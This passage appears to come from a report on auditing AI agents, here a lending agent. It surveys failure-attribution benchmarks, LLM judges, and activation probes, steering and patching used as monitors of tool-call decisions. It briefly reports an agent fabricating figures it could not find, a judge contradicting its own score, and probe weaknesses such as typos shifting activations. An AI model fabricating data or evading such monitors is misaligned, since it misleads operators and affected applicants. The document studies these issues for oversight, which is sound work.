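| 2. The model summarises this as "Income verified: €2,140" | The summary drops the warning | The agent asks for the missing payslip, then approves |
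| 3. The agent refuses the loan | It never checks the original reply | The agent finds the warning, asks for the payslip and approves |

All three mistakes are decisive. The rule selects step 1 if a tool's reply counts as a step, and step 2 if only the model's own actions do. The lender's engineers would probably choose step 2 because they can fix it, but the applicant needs to know about step 1 to dispute the figure.

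### How researchers establish the right answer

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts divided the runs among themselves, labelled them, and marked the labels they were unsure of. Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until everybody agreed, then checked each other's work. The labelling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run.

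The experts read and discussed the logs but didn't rerun corrected steps, so each label is a judgement about what would have happened if the step had been corrected. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts had to pick the most severe mistake, which isn't necessarily the earliest.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used replay instead. Their agents changed bookings and orders for simulated customers, and a run succeeded if the database ended in the right state. For each failed run, they looked for the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce that state. Among 596 failures by one small model, only 66 (11%) had such a step. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, for example by handing the customer to a person while the task was still possible. On another benchmark, the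 share of failures with such a step was 87% for GPT-4.1 agents dealing with telecom customers.

When no step made the failure inevitable, the label goes, purely by convention, to the point where the agent gave up. That makes some benchmarks easy to game. On the sets where agents mostly gave up, a program that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time.

Part of a reviewer's apparent error can therefore be a disagreement about definitions. In one set of runs, a language model found the labelled step 41% of the time. When Naagarajan and Streif told it to name the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose to 85%.

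### What one experiment found in 83 runs

Chaduvula and colleagues compared feature scores with a method that reads whole traces. For the feature scores, they trained two simple models to decide whether a job advertisement was for an IT job, and used LIME and SHAP to explain the predictions. They then altered the inputs slightly and checked whether the most important words stayed in the same order. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the rankings scored 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network. These scores measure only stability, so a ranking with a high score can still be wrong.

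The agent experiment used two benchmarks. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent running on o4-mini handled 50 requests from simulated airline customers. In AssistantBench, an agent running on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 tasks on the web. GPT-5 read each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded. It judged whether the agent had pursued the user's goal, kept to a plan, chosen suitable tools, called them correctly, tracked the state of the task, and recovered from errors.

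The clearest result concerned state tracking, which fails when, for example, an agent relies on an outdated constraint. In the airline runs, the judge flagged this problem in 52.6% of failures and 19.4% of successes, a ratio of 2.7. The percentages imply these counts:

| Airline runs | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent state tracking | 10 | 6 |
| No such problem | 9 | 25 |

Elsewhere the paper counts 22 failures and 28 successes, so a few runs may be in the wrong column. With so few runs, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio is 1.2 to 6.3. The result is also more likely to be due to chance because state tracking was the most striking of six problems tested.

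Even if the association is real, it doesn't prove that poor state tracking caused the failures. Difficult requests could cause both. The judge may also have scored runs more harshly when they were visibly going badly, even though it wasn't given the outcome. To test whether state tracking was the cause, someone would have to correct the state and rerun the agent. Chaduvula and colleagues describe their conclusions as mainly correlational.

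The table is also a poor guide to any single run, because six runs succeeded despite the problem and nine failed without it. The paper compares the judge's flags with outcomes, not with steps that people had labelled, so it doesn't show how often the judge found the right place in the log.

AssistantBench adds little evidence because only two of its 33 runs succeeded. The judge flagged a poor choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. Even if tool choice had nothing to do with success, there would be a 29% chance that none of the 15 flags fell on a successful run.

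### Scores on Who&When and its successors

Who&When measures whether a reviewer finds the right step, and the first scores were low. Using the best method for each task, GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. It found the agent most often by reading the whole log at once, and the step most often by reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake.

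Three 2026 papers report much better results. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and *FALAT* (2026) use language models to trace how steps depend on each other. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) uses a small ranking program instead of a language model. It trains the program on features such as a step's position, its length and signs of an error.

| Share of runs with the exact step correct | 126 short runs, automatically built teams | 58 longer runs, one hand-built team | All 184 |
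|---|---|---|---|
| Always naming the first step (short runs) or last step (longer runs) | 16% | 12% | 15% |
| Best 2025 method, without the task's correct answer | 17% | 9% | – |
| Ranking program | 37% | 24% | 33% |
| FALAT | 46% | 29% | 41% |
| DeFA | – | – | 53% |

The ranking program was trained on Who&When's labels, so it might do worse elsewhere. Still, its score suggests that some of the benchmark's labels can be predicted from fairly superficial features.

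Newer models explain only some of the progress. When Deng and colleagues had GLM-5.2, the model behind DeFA's best score, read each log in one pass, it found the exact step in only 17.9% of runs. DeFA's accuracy falls sharply on longer runs, to 17.2% for those of 33 to 130 steps. Across all runs, DeFA came within three steps of the step labeled as the error 71.7% of the time, which would often be close enough to decide which steps to rerun, but not to tell an applicant what went wrong.

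Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor, plants errors in runs, which makes the right answer more certain but may also make the errors easier to spot than natural ones. On 300 of its text runs, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3%, and the same model found it in 69.7% with a single reading. DeFA named the correct type of error in only 41%.

AgentRx, also from 2026, is both a dataset of 115 failed runs with nine categories of error and a method that checks runs against rules, some taken from the tools' definitions. In a comparison by Deng and colleagues, the method found the exact step that went wrong in 36% to 40% of Who&When runs, depending on the model.

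### How DeFA searches a log

DeFA builds two graphs, in the spirit of the provenance graphs described earlier, and then has a model choose a step:

1. Shorten very long steps. A model works out the conventions of the log, and ordinary code uses them to link each tool request to its result and each delegated task to its execution.
2. Split a long run into segments. For each segment, the model reads the full text of that segment and summaries of the others.
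3. Add a link wherever a later step uses something from an earlier one, such as a figure in a calculation. This completes the first graph.
4. List every step that may have broken a requirement of the task.
5. Trace where each suspected error came from, and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected it. This produces the second graph.
6. For each plausible cause, ask whether the agent could have done better at that point, and whether a correct step would have led to success. Choose the step with the best evidence.

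In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that ranked *Demon Slayer* tenth. At step 16, another agent left out *Demon Slayer* and included the film just below it. The answer at step 19 was five films instead of six. DeFA linked the three steps and identified step 16 as the error, because the table from step 12 contained the right entry.

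When Deng and colleagues withheld the second graph's links from the final choice but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. In the full system, the candidates included the labelled step in 83.2% of runs, and the final choice was right in about 63% of those runs.

In step 6, the model predicts what a correction would have done without rerunning the agent, so the lender should treat the answer as a suggestion for which step to correct and rerun.

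Such suggestions can help even when many are wrong. Deng and colleagues added DeFA's diagnoses to a system that rewrites an agent's skills after failures, and accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's own analysis. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods could identify which agent caused the most failures across many runs, despite poor accuracy on individual runs. Engineers can use that kind of result, but a loan applicant needs to know what went wrong in a single run.

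### Finding every error in a trace

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labels every error that annotators found, rather than a single decisive step. It has 841 errors in 148 traces of agents that searched the web or fixed software. A model has to give both the location and the category of each error. In 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the web traces and 5% on the software traces, or 11% overall. Many traces were too long for the models to read.

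In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), Madvil, Dym and colleagues report scores of 61.6% and 63.8% for a system from their employer, Deepchecks. The system has GPT-5.4 assess each model call and tool call separately, then checks the whole run for problems such as the agent repeating a failed action. GPT-5.4 scored only 14.6% and 1.4% when it read each trace in one pass.

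These scores are the share of reported errors that were correct. A reviewer who correctly reports two of a trace's ten errors, and nothing else, scores 100%. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) instead measures the share of labelled errors that a system finds, which would be 20% here. Both papers call their measure "joint accuracy", so a buyer should ask which one a supplier means.

Some of TRAIL's labels are inconsistent or overlap. Madvil and colleagues point to a trace in which an agent repeatedly passed invalid arguments to a tool for scrolling down a page. The annotators blamed the tool call at steps 4 and 5, but at steps 6 and 7 they blamed the model that wrote the arguments. Annotators also sometimes labelled the same behaviour as both deviating from the goal and not following instructions, which are separate categories in the benchmark.

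### How well people do

Deshpande and colleagues report that people took about 30 minutes to annotate a web trace and 40 minutes to annotate a software trace. Four rounds of verification brought the totals to 110 and 120 minutes and changed between 5% and 6% of the steps reviewed. The annotators didn't check information outside the trace, which would have taken longer. A reviewer of the loan run would have to look outside the trace to check the income company's figure.

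At the Who&When average of 27 minutes per run, a lender with 1,000 runs a day would need about 450 hours of review a day. Realistically, its reviewers could read only the disputed cases and a sample of the others.

These annotation figures don't show how many errors a reviewer working alone would miss, or whether a summary or graph would help. Kim and colleagues didn't test this for LEDGER's graphs either. A useful test would be to plant known errors in several logs, give some reviewers a graph and others the plain transcript, and compare the time they took and the errors they found. The planted errors should include some that the graph or summary leaves out, like the missing payslip, because a convenient overview could also make reviewers less likely to open the original record.

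### A language model as the reviewer

A language model can read far more runs than people can. DeFA makes about nine model calls per run, few enough that even a small lender could afford to use it on every complaint.

But a model may not be able to tell whether a run failed. Naagarajan and Streif asked a model with 24 billion parameters to judge airline and retail runs, and it called 99% of them failures. It gave a random failed run a higher confidence of failure than a random successful one only 43% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. A successful run and a failed one can end with the same polite message but leave the database in different states. A stronger model would probably do better, but it would have the same difficulty if the log didn't contain the final state of the database.

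The judge's explanations can also be unreliable. In an example from Madvil and colleagues, an agent couldn't find two airflow figures it needed from a YouTube video, so it made them up. The judge gave the final step 2 out of 5 for its reasoning, but its written explanation called the figures correct, a contradiction that anyone who kept only the score would miss.

An operator that relies on such a verdict therefore needs to record it in the same detail as the agent's own steps. Otherwise, the lender could tell a regulator in September that a model had cleared the March run, but not which model it was or whether it had been given the payslip warning.

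Automatic review may be most useful for deciding which runs people should read. The best detector that Naagarajan and Streif tested uses the model's internal activity, which customers of a hosted model usually can't see. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the detector wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. At the precision they report, it would flag about 127 runs, including 32 real failures. People would read about 127 runs instead of 1,000, but they would miss 18 failures. The paper also recommends keeping the alerts in the audit trail, so that a company can't quietly discard the runs that look bad.

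### Successful runs with bad reasons

Failure attribution can start only after someone has established that a run failed. Benchmarks come with correct answers, but a lender often doesn't know whether it was right to refuse a loan.

A correct result can also come from a bad process. Suppose an agent approves a loan for someone who qualifies, but uses an income figure from another applicant's file instead of calling the income tool. This run has no decisive error under the definition in Who&When, because it didn't fail. Who&When and AgentRx contain only failed runs. Wang and colleagues note that a correct answer doesn't show whether the agent's tool calls were justified or which evidence supported its claims.

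TRAIL does include successful runs, and its labels cover some faults of this kind, such as an agent that skipped a planned search and answered from the model's own knowledge. The airline experiment suggests that such faults are common. The judge flagged poor error recovery in 68% of successful runs and the same share of failed runs, and incorrect tool calls in 45% of successful runs and 32% of failed ones. Some of these flags may be wrong or trivial, but a company that reviewed only failed runs would not check the flags in successful ones.

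*AgentLTL* (2026) sorts answers into four groups by whether they are correct and whether the trace contains grounds for them. It also tests how well missing grounds predict a wrong answer, so it counts a correct answer without grounds as a false alarm. An auditor would treat that answer as a real finding, because a bank subject to Regulation B must give the actual reasons for refusing credit even when the refusal was right.

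## Can the model's internals show why it called a tool?

A log records the model's input and output, and a rerun shows how the output changes with the input. Interpretability researchers study the calculation inside the model that turns one into the other. In 2026, several groups examined the point at which an agent decides whether to call a tool. In the loan run, this comes just before a₀, when the model could have answered the application straight away but called the income tool instead.

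### Activations, probes, sparse features and patching

A language model processes text in layers. For every token it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds to those numbers. The final list at the last token of the prompt determines how likely each possible next token is. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record or change these numbers.

The simplest way to read activations is a linear probe, a small formula that researchers fit to labelled examples, such as requests that did and did not need a tool. It calculates

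p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability. With only two activations, h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is 82%. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random positive example a higher probability than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A high score means that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

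A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the activations h into a much longer list of features, z = φ(Wh + c), where W and c are learned in training and φ sets most of the results to zero. The SAE is trained to produce features from which a second formula can rebuild h. An SAE for one small model has about 20,000 features, of which at most 80 are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

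Activation patching tests what causes a model to call a tool. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, one that leads to a tool call and one that doesn't, then copies the activations at one layer and one token from the first run into the second. If the model now calls the tool, the copied activations carried something that affects the decision. Replay with an altered input works the same way, but replaces part of the text instead of activations.

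### The Barclays monitor

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe a monitor that combines probes with sparse features. Both work at the bank Barclays, and they published the paper in May. Their monitor reads a model's state immediately before each action:

1. Take the text available to the agent at that point, without the action that follows.
2. Run the model on it, and average the activations over the last 32 tokens at several layers.
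3. Convert the averages into sparse features.
4. Use one probe to estimate whether the step needs a tool, and another to rate the risk of the next call as low, medium or high.

An operator could then hold a risky call for approval, or step in when the agent seems to need a tool but isn't about to call one.

Tatsat and Shater trained the probes for two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, on recorded agent runs from NVIDIA's Nemotron dataset. They tested the probes on held-out runs and on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark they had not used for training. For comparison, they also trained a plain probe, which reads the activations directly instead of through an SAE.

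| Share of steps where the answer on tool need was correct | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs, probe on sparse features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Held-out runs, plain probe | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Held-out runs, always answering "tool needed" | 52% | 51% |
| BFCL, probe on sparse features | 87.7% | 77.7% |
| BFCL, plain probe | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| BFCL, always answering "tool needed" | about 88% | about 88% |

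On the held-out runs, both kinds of probe do far better than always giving the same answer, and the plain probe predicts best. The BFCL figures are higher, but they are weaker evidence that the probes work, because the paper's error rates imply that about 88% of BFCL steps needed a tool. A program that always answered "tool needed" would have matched the sparse probe on GPT-OSS and beaten it on Gemma.

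The risk probe has a similar problem. It was right on 90.3% of held-out tool calls for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma, but labeling every call low-risk would have been right on 89% and 87%. It caught 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, which is more informative than overall accuracy. In a trading example from BFCL, it rated all five steps high-risk, including two that only looked up information.

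Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy of sparse features because an auditor can inspect them. Some features are fairly clear, such as a risk feature labelled "usernames, passwords, authentication". But the features that most strongly indicate a tool is needed have labels like "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". In a lending agent, these features would presumably be active at nearly every step.

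They also removed the strongest features by setting them to zero. Removing ten features changed the tool-need probe's output on 4 of 10 steps for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed it on 1 of 10 for Gemma. However, they recalculated only the probe's output and did not let the model act on the altered state. They acknowledge that the experiment tested what the monitor relies on, not what made the model call a tool.

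The monitor may be most useful for warning of missed tool calls. On held-out tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. In the held-out test, the probe also gave false alarms on 23% of the steps that didn't need a tool.

### Needing a tool and calling one

In the Barclays study, a step "needed" a tool if the next action in the dataset was a tool call. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed without one. They trained a probe to predict this label from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models.

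The probe was also more accurate than the models' written assessments of whether they needed a tool. When asked for this assessment first, Llama 3.1 8B described calling a tool but never produced a valid call, so its accuracy on the tasks fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The probe still worked on that model.

Models often act against this signal. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared when four small models needed a tool with when they called one. In arithmetic, the two didn't match in 26.5% to 54.0% of decisions. The model either called a calculator for a problem it could reliably solve alone, or didn't call one for a problem it couldn't.

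Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and similar directions would suggest that need drives the call. At the last token in the late layers, where the model's next token is largely determined, the two directions were almost at right angles. They were more alike in some earlier layers, so need could still play a part. But a high reading of tool need just before a₀ would not establish that the model called the income tool because of that need.

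### A direction that switches calls on and off

Researchers have to change the model's activations and watch what it does to find out what drives the call. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) published such an experiment in October, in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* They used coding requests in which a single verb decides the outcome. The model calls a tool when asked to "write" a function but answers in text when asked to "discuss" it. They collected 500 such pairs and kept 200 of them for testing.

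Patching showed where in the model this difference ends up. In Qwen3-8B, copying the activations at layer 24 and the last token from a "write" prompt into its "discuss" partner produced a tool call in every test pair. Gong and colleagues then averaged the difference over the other 300 pairs:

μ = average of (h for "write" − h for "discuss").

Adding this single list of numbers, μ, to the activations for the "discuss" prompts made the model call a tool every time, and subtracting it from those for the "write" prompts stopped the calls. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (August 2026) had already described a direction that, in five models, moved the rate of tool calls from near 0 to near 1.

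Gong and colleagues kept only pairs in which the verb changed the outcome, so their tests on other tasks matter more. They applied μ from the coding pairs, without recalculating it, to decisions from τ²-Bench. In that benchmark, an agent helps telecom customers over many turns, with 16 to 43 tools and at least 5,000 tokens of context. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting μ stopped 36.7% of the calls the model was about to make, and adding it produced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model was about to write text. Random changes of the same size stopped 1.5% of the calls and produced no new ones.

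They repeated the procedure on six more models, each with its own μ. The table gives the average of the two rates in the telecom tasks. It also gives the share of calls they stopped when a request only implied that a tool was needed, for example by mentioning that something wasn't done yet.

| Model | Telecom decisions switched | Calls stopped for requests without an action verb |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.2% | 100.0% |
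| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2% | 100.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 83.5% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 70.3% | 35.5% |

This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the models' behaviour changed. But it covers only the choice between calling a tool and answering in text. Gong and colleagues did not test whether the calls went to the right tool or had valid arguments. Subtracting μ can stop a call, but that doesn't show what in the prompt led to it.

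### Calling as the default

Gong and colleagues looked for that source by removing parts of the prompt. The template that tells the model how to format a tool call had the greatest effect. With the full prompt, the probability that Qwen3-8B called a tool was 85% for a neutral coding request and 0.4% for a request to analyse code. For both requests, the probability was close to zero without the template and close to 100% with the template alone. Calling a tool therefore seems to be the default, and words like "discuss" suppress it. When the researchers removed the contributions of five of the model's 655,360 internal features, it called a tool for 25.5% of the "discuss" requests.

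This would be awkward to explain. If somebody asks why the agent called the income tool, the lender would like to point to something in the application, but the true answer may be that the prompt's template makes tool calls more likely and nothing in the application made one less likely.

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, found a similar default by another route. Their six models called a tool in over 90% of the cases that required one, but held back in only 2% to 42% of the cases where they should have, such as when the user had left out necessary details. The researchers identified SAE features that go with calling and others that go with not calling. They defined m as the average activation of the first group minus that of the second, and fitted

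P(call) = σ(βm + β₀).

β₀ was positive for all six models, so they called a tool more than half the time when the two groups were equally active (m = 0). If only the balance between the groups mattered, β₀ would be zero and the rate at m = 0 would be 50%. For Qwen3.5-4B, β was 4.0 and β₀ about 2.1, which put the rate at 89%.

To test causation, Shi and colleagues shifted the activations by the amount that should cancel β₀. Overall accuracy rose by about 1 to 5 percentage points in four models, mainly because those models made fewer unnecessary calls. It fell slightly in the two Gemma models, where the features barely separated right calls from wrong ones. β₀ also depends partly on which features the researchers chose, because equal activation is not necessarily equal evidence. The tests covered only single decisions, not runs of several steps.

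### Which tool, and with what data

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how language models choose between tools. For each tool, they averaged the model's activations over two or three example requests. Adding the difference between two tools' averages to the activations switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of test pairs, depending on the model.

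Reading the model's choice of tool from its activations is less reliable than changing that choice by altering them. A separate program given only the request identified the right tool about as well as the activations did. A probe that appears to detect the decision may therefore be detecting the topic of the request. For example, it could be picking up the mention of income in a loan application, which is there whether or not the model is about to look up the applicant's income.

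Wu and colleagues checked this by shuffling the list of tools, which sometimes changes the model's choice for the same request. For Gemma 3 4B, the reading matched the model's choice for the same order 172 times and its choice for the other order 75 times. For Qwen3 4B, both counts were 76, no better than chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, they were 92 and 80, which did not pass the test the researchers had set in advance. They also tried and failed to control the value of an argument, so their method would not help explain a particular number in a call.

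Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, tested whether a linear probe could detect from a model's activations that one tool call used the output of another. Their agent ran on Qwen3-32B in a simulated shop. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.792 for a formula that used only the order of the calls. The activations thus contain something like the *derive* arrows of a provenance graph. But patching the activations never changed the agent's next call, so it is unclear whether the model uses this information.

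When Sun and Kazakov replaced one valid identifier with another, the links that the probe found between tool calls hardly changed. A probe like this probably wouldn't reveal that a tool had returned the wrong income. An operator with a complete log also has little need for it. Sun and Kazakov established the correct links by searching the arguments of later calls for text from an earlier call's output, and the operator could do the same.

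### Invented buttons on real websites

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied these techniques to a failure that occurs in practice. The agent in their November case study runs on Qwen2.5-7B and browses live websites. At each step, it has to pick from a list of the actions the page allows. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it picked something that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't contain.

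A probe predicted invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80 before the agent had written anything. The researchers also shifted the activations along the direction of a similar probe, placed slightly later in the output. This corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At these rates, invented actions would fall from 326 to about 96 per 1,000.

Explaining the failure was much harder. The researchers could not trace it to a small part of the model, and their best combination of changes to individual components fixed only 8.9% of the cases. Patching showed that the list of actions mattered, but not which property of it. The list's importance also varied, because in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same page element before and could copy it from its history. The SAE features that differed most between valid and invented actions mostly had to do with unrelated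 words.

They also had a problem that occurs in replay. Patching works best with two prompts that differ in one controlled respect, but two steps of a web agent usually involve different pages and histories. When the researchers created pairs by removing the valid action that the agent had chosen, the agent invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the rest of the run then took a different course.

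When the researchers presented the same actions in the prompt as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a format for structured data, the probe became much less accurate and the correction lost much of its effect. Evidently the probe had partly learned how the actions were formatted.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the techniques can detect a decision before the agent acts and steer the agent away from failure, but can't explain how the agent reaches the decision. They studied one small model and one kind of failure. They also used an SAE trained on ordinary text, so one trained on agent runs might find more useful features.

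### Obstacles for an operator

Most operators can't use these techniques because they access the model through a provider's service that returns text but not activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) explores how to build a monitor on one model and move it to another. Using the monitor still requires access to the second model's activations, so this doesn't help operators who rely on a hosted service. A provider could run the probes itself and return the readings with each response, but the operator would have to trust them.

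An operator that runs an open-weight model doesn't need to store activations. The text and the weights determine them, apart from rounding, so the operator can keep the text and weights and recalculate the activations if a dispute arises. For a model with 36 layers and 4,096 two-byte activations per token in each layer, a prompt of 20,000 tokens would produce about 5.9 gigabytes of activations, compared with 80 kilobytes of text.

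The probes also need maintenance. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long contexts and conversations of several turns, both common for agents. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typing errors are enough to shift the activations that probes read. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) suggests that probes trained to estimate whether a model's answer is correct fail on new kinds of data because the relationship between the activations and that information changes, even though the activations still contain it. The lender would have to retest its probes on each of its 17 new prompt versions and log which probe version produced each reading.

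Like SHAP scores, these readings cover one step at a time and can miss a cause several steps back. It is also uncertain whether acting on them would improve whole runs. Wu and colleagues used the readings to choose tools in 20 live airline tasks. Across five models, the change in success rate ranged from −30 to +5 percentage points, and with so few tasks none of the changes was statistically significant.

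Finally, a feature is not the kind of specific reason that Regulation B requires for a refusal. An applicant could not learn what to do next from "Feature 90,074 at layer 23, numbers and numerical data, was active," and an examiner could not compare it with the lender's policy. These studies also covered tool calls, so even a good translation of their features would explain why the agent checked the income but not why it refused the loan.

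### Checking a stated reason

Supporters of this research can accept most of these objections and still argue that internal signals are a useful check on the reasons an agent gives. Written reasoning can omit the factor that mattered, and a probe provides evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Sun and colleagues' result supports this argument, since their probe beat the models' own assessments. Tatsat and Shater likewise present their monitor as a supplement to logs and outside tests.

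Suppose the agent wrote in March that it called the income tool because it could not assess the application otherwise. A reviewer would have grounds to doubt that explanation if a probe that the lender had tested on prompt version 41 gave a 5% probability that a tool was needed.

The probe's error rate affects how much a reviewer should doubt an agent's account when the probe contradicts it. The plain probe for GPT-OSS was wrong on about 18% of held-out steps. If an agent made 1,000 true statements about whether it needed a tool, a probe with that error rate would contradict about 180 of them. A reviewer could use such conflicts to decide which cases to rerun, but not to reject the agent's account outright.

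A reviewer with access to the weights could also use patching to check the statement "The January note made no difference". The reviewer would first run the refusal step with the note and without it, and comparing the two runs would show whether the note changed the decision. The reviewer would then copy the activations at the last token from the run without the note into the run with it, one layer at a time. If the refusal turns into an approval, the layer gives a rough idea of where the note's influence reached the decision. Patching would thus help explain how the note changed the decision, which is more useful to the model's developers than to the applicant.
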